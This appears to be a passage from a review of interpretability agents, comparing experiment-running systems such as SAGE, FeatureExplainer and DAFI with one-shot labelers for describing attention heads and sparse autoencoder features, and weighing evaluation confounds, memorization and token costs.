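Some of the published explanations are doubtful. Earlier researchers described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would match the published explanation less well than a system that wrote "previous-token head". In another circuit, both systems found heads whose behavior did not consistently match the published description.

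Claude could also recall some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the circuit from the Mary and John example, without letting it run experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of that circuit. Claude did not recall the circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but it guessed an explanation close to the published one. If both systems can recall or guess an answer, they will score similarly no matter how useful the agent's experiments are.

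To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the experimental results for the GPT-2 version of the Mary and John circuit. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At α = 0 the results are intact, and at α = 1 their original order is gone. Both systems' accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially, so memory alone cannot explain their scores. The stable scores at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because Claude could have relied on memory or still seen the main pattern through the noise. Noise affected both systems in much the same way, so the test gives no sign that the agent used the evidence better.

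The scores also did not reflect how each system reached its explanations. The agent checked whether its explanations held for new kinds of sentence, for example by replacing the two people with a company and its client. The one-pass system could not do this, and the researchers consider such checks a key advantage of the agent. But for someone who only wants a description, better experiments matter only if they make it more accurate. The study did not test the descriptions on new sentences, where one that generalizes better would score higher.

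### Swapping attention heads

The researchers also devised a score that does not use the published explanations. Both systems' descriptions served to sort the heads into groups with the same function. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's output. The researchers exchanged the weights that determine where each head looks (KQ), then separately those that determine what it passes on (OV), and defined the distance between two heads as

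distance = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the network's predictions changed and is zero if they stayed the same. For each head, let p be its average distance to the other heads in its group and q its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(q − p) / max(p, q)

The score is close to 1 if the head is much more similar to its own group than to any other group, and negative if it would fit better in another group. The table gives the average scores for the five circuits in which the researchers ran this test.

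| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent scores higher on two circuits and the one-pass system on three. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs of the same system, except on the circuit for objects in boxes, where the one-pass system has a small lead. So the second score, which doubtful expert labels cannot distort, also shows no general benefit from letting Claude choose the experiments.

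This score measures only which heads a system groups together, so two systems could describe the same groups very differently and get the same score. It also doesn't fully solve the memory problem, because the experts' groups score well, and a model that had memorized them would too.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Three recent agents describe sparse autoencoder features, which are units in the usual sense. Their developers all report large gains, but how large depends heavily on the measure.

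In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that considers several explanations of a feature at once. GPT-5 reads ten exemplars and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, receives the actual activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another text. A final review can lead to more tests before GPT-5 combines the accepted explanations.

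The comparison with one-shot labeling was fairly well controlled. The baseline, Neuronpedia's method, used GPT-5 and the same exemplars. Han and colleagues tested 120 features, ten from each of four layers in each of three language models.

The table gives two measures, averaged over the four layers. For "generative accuracy", a model writes sentences from the description, and the score is the share that activate the feature at least half as strongly as its best exemplar. "Predictive accuracy" is a simulation score on held-out texts with high, medium and low activations.

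| Language model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 overall. But SAGE accepts an explanation when a text written from it activates the feature, so this measure is almost the same as the one that guided the agent. Predictive accuracy is more informative because SAGE did not optimize for it. It rose only from 0.64 to 0.71, but SAGE was ahead in 11 of the 12 layers and tied in the other.

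One example shows where some of the gain may come from. The one-shot description of a feature in Qwen3-4B was negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature responds only to "can't". Supporters of agents expect experiments to produce this kind of correction, and a simulator given the corrected description would stop predicting activations on "don't".

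Some of the gain could also come from the style of SAGE's final descriptions, which are long and often list the exact tokens that activate the feature and how strongly. This detail helps a simulator, so a one-shot labeler told to write in the same style might close part of the gap without running any experiments. SAGE's result is still the best evidence among the three studies that experiments improve descriptions when the model stays the same.

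### When the agent has already seen the test

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* also holds the model fixed, but it picks the best description using the same measures that guide its agent, FeatureExplainer. It compares each original description with up to four refined ones, so the refined descriptions' high combined win rate is weak evidence that refinement helps. The paper's breakdown by round is more informative because it shows how often each candidate came first.

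| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
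| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

For Claude and Gemini, the shares are close to the 20% that each candidate would get by chance. For GPT-4o mini, the one-shot description won more often than the description from any single round. The refined descriptions may resemble one another and split their wins, so the table does not show that refinement made the descriptions worse. But it gives no evidence that they steadily improve from round to round.

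The paper's detailed examples support the same conclusion. For the feature that turned out to respond to informal French, texts written from the one-shot description activated it no more than the control texts did. After one round of refinement, the two groups differed in activation by 2.24 standard deviations, and after two rounds by 2.53. The third round's description did worse than chance, at −0.72, and the fourth reached 1.39. An agent that always kept its latest description would have lost much of its early progress.

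For another feature, the one-shot description, "Terms related to medical research and methodologies", ranked above all four refinements. The refinements had shifted to pharmacology and geometry, and three of them mentioned Spanish word forms. The highest-ranked description was "Coding snippets and equations", which came from a separate part of the system that searches for features. The paper takes this as a sign that the feature is polysemantic, which is plausible, but the refinements had also become more complicated without becoming more accurate.

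Whether experimenting helps also depends on the model. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the UCSD group tried to run MAIA on three open vision-language models, which did not work well because they failed to write working code and lost track of images in long prompts. With models like these, the one-shot labeler would easily outscore the agent in a same-model comparison, however useful experiments are in principle. GPT-4o mini can run the experiments, but it seems to gain less from them than Claude and Gemini do.

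The third agent, DAFI, has a better measure but the same problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (*From Input to Output*, 2026) designed it to describe what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the model's output, and how the two are connected. DAFI runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It writes the three descriptions, scores them, and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds.

The score for the first description combines two tests. Activation coverage is the share of texts written to fit the description that activate the feature. Boundary rejection is the share of closely related texts, written to fall just outside the description, that leave it inactive. The Input score is their harmonic mean:

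Input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

The second test can catch descriptions that are too narrow, which most tests on generated inputs miss. If a unit responds to pets and its description is "dogs", a text about cats falls just outside the description. If that text activates the unit, boundary rejection falls.

On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's Input score was 91.4% and SAGE's was 78.3%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experimenting, because SAGE is also an experiment-running agent. Liu and colleagues also don't explicitly say that SAGE ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DAFI's first drafts, which the model wrote from Neuronpedia's exemplars before any refinement, scored 82.1%, more than SAGE's final descriptions. Much of DAFI's lead therefore didn't come from its experiments, and may come from a different model, different instructions or a test that favors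 DAFI.

DAFI's first drafts and final descriptions come from the same model. Refinement raised the Input score from 82.1% to 91.4%. In a larger set of 250 features, the lower of each feature's two test results improved for 35% and stayed the same for 64%.

Part of this gain is probably luck, because DAFI reports the scores from the round it selects and doesn't test the winner on new texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a description has a true success rate of 70% on both tests, and that each test uses five texts. DAFI requires 80%, so at least four of the five texts must succeed. The chance of this is 53% for one test and 28% for both. If the agent tried four times, writing new texts each time but never improving the description, it would pass at least once 73% of the time.

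Liu and colleagues checked their scoring with a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and two of the researchers rated 40 features without knowing the scores. Both checks gave broadly similar results to the original scoring. But the second model was used only to check the output and connection scores, and the researchers' ratings were compared only with the connection scores. Neither check tested whether the Input score would stay about the same on new texts.

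DAFI's gains were larger for descriptions of a feature's effect on the output. On the 250 features, its first drafts scored 32.5% and its final descriptions 69.5%. Token Change, which describes the words a feature promotes without refining the description, scored 27.8% on the smaller set. Experiments may be more useful here because exemplars show little about what a feature does to the output. But DAFI can also change the strength of its interventions and the prompts it uses, so some of the improvement may come from finding conditions under which the effect is easier to describe.

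### Testing every word

DAFI can also collect evidence without exemplars. It inserts each of about 256,000 vocabulary entries into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. Descriptions that began from this scan scored 72.7% before refinement and 88.5% after, so refinement helped more when the starting evidence was poorer. The final score was still below the 91.4% DAFI reached from exemplars.

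The scan sometimes found responses that the exemplars did not show. The 45 available exemplars for one feature mostly contained the English word "the", but the scan also found strong responses to "Nella" and "Nel", Italian for "in the". A fixed scan revealed this without the agent having to form a hypothesis.

Another feature did not respond to any entry presented alone. When DAFI put "Despite" in front of the entries, the feature responded to words such as "flawless" and "manageable". A fixed scan of single words would have missed this, but DAFI asked for follow-up scans for only five of the 100 features, so such cases were uncommon.

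### The cost of refinement

The agents use far more computation than one-shot labelers, and the amounts vary widely. The figures below are in tokens per feature. They come from different models and setups, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|
| One-shot description, GPT-4o mini | 727 |
| FeatureExplainer, GPT-4o mini | 16,867 |
| DAFI | 758,000 |
| SAGE, as measured by Liu and colleagues | 796,000 |

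FeatureExplainer makes 13 model calls where the one-shot method makes one, and it costs 34 times as much. That is still only 0.6 cents per feature. The paper's estimate with GPT-5.4, a much more expensive model, is about 12 cents. The UCSD group paid at least 65 cents per unit for MAIA.

Liu and colleagues also had Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, do DAFI's task on 25 features with the same model. With a token limit, it used 3.1 million tokens per feature and had an Input score of 84.0%. That was about four times DAFI's average use, and the limit only stopped it from starting new rounds, so it probably completed just one round for most features. Without a limit, it used 13.3 million tokens per feature and scored 94.0%. More rounds again raised the score by about ten points, but Claude Code could also read its scores after each round and revise its descriptions to pass.

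None of these comparisons gives the one-shot labeler the same amount of computation as the agent. GPT-4o mini could write 23 one-shot descriptions with the tokens FeatureExplainer uses on one feature, though testing them would take some of those tokens. A program could then test each description once and keep the best, much as DnD does with its five candidates. If an agent still did better on new inputs, the gain would have to come from learning between experiments, not just from having more attempts.
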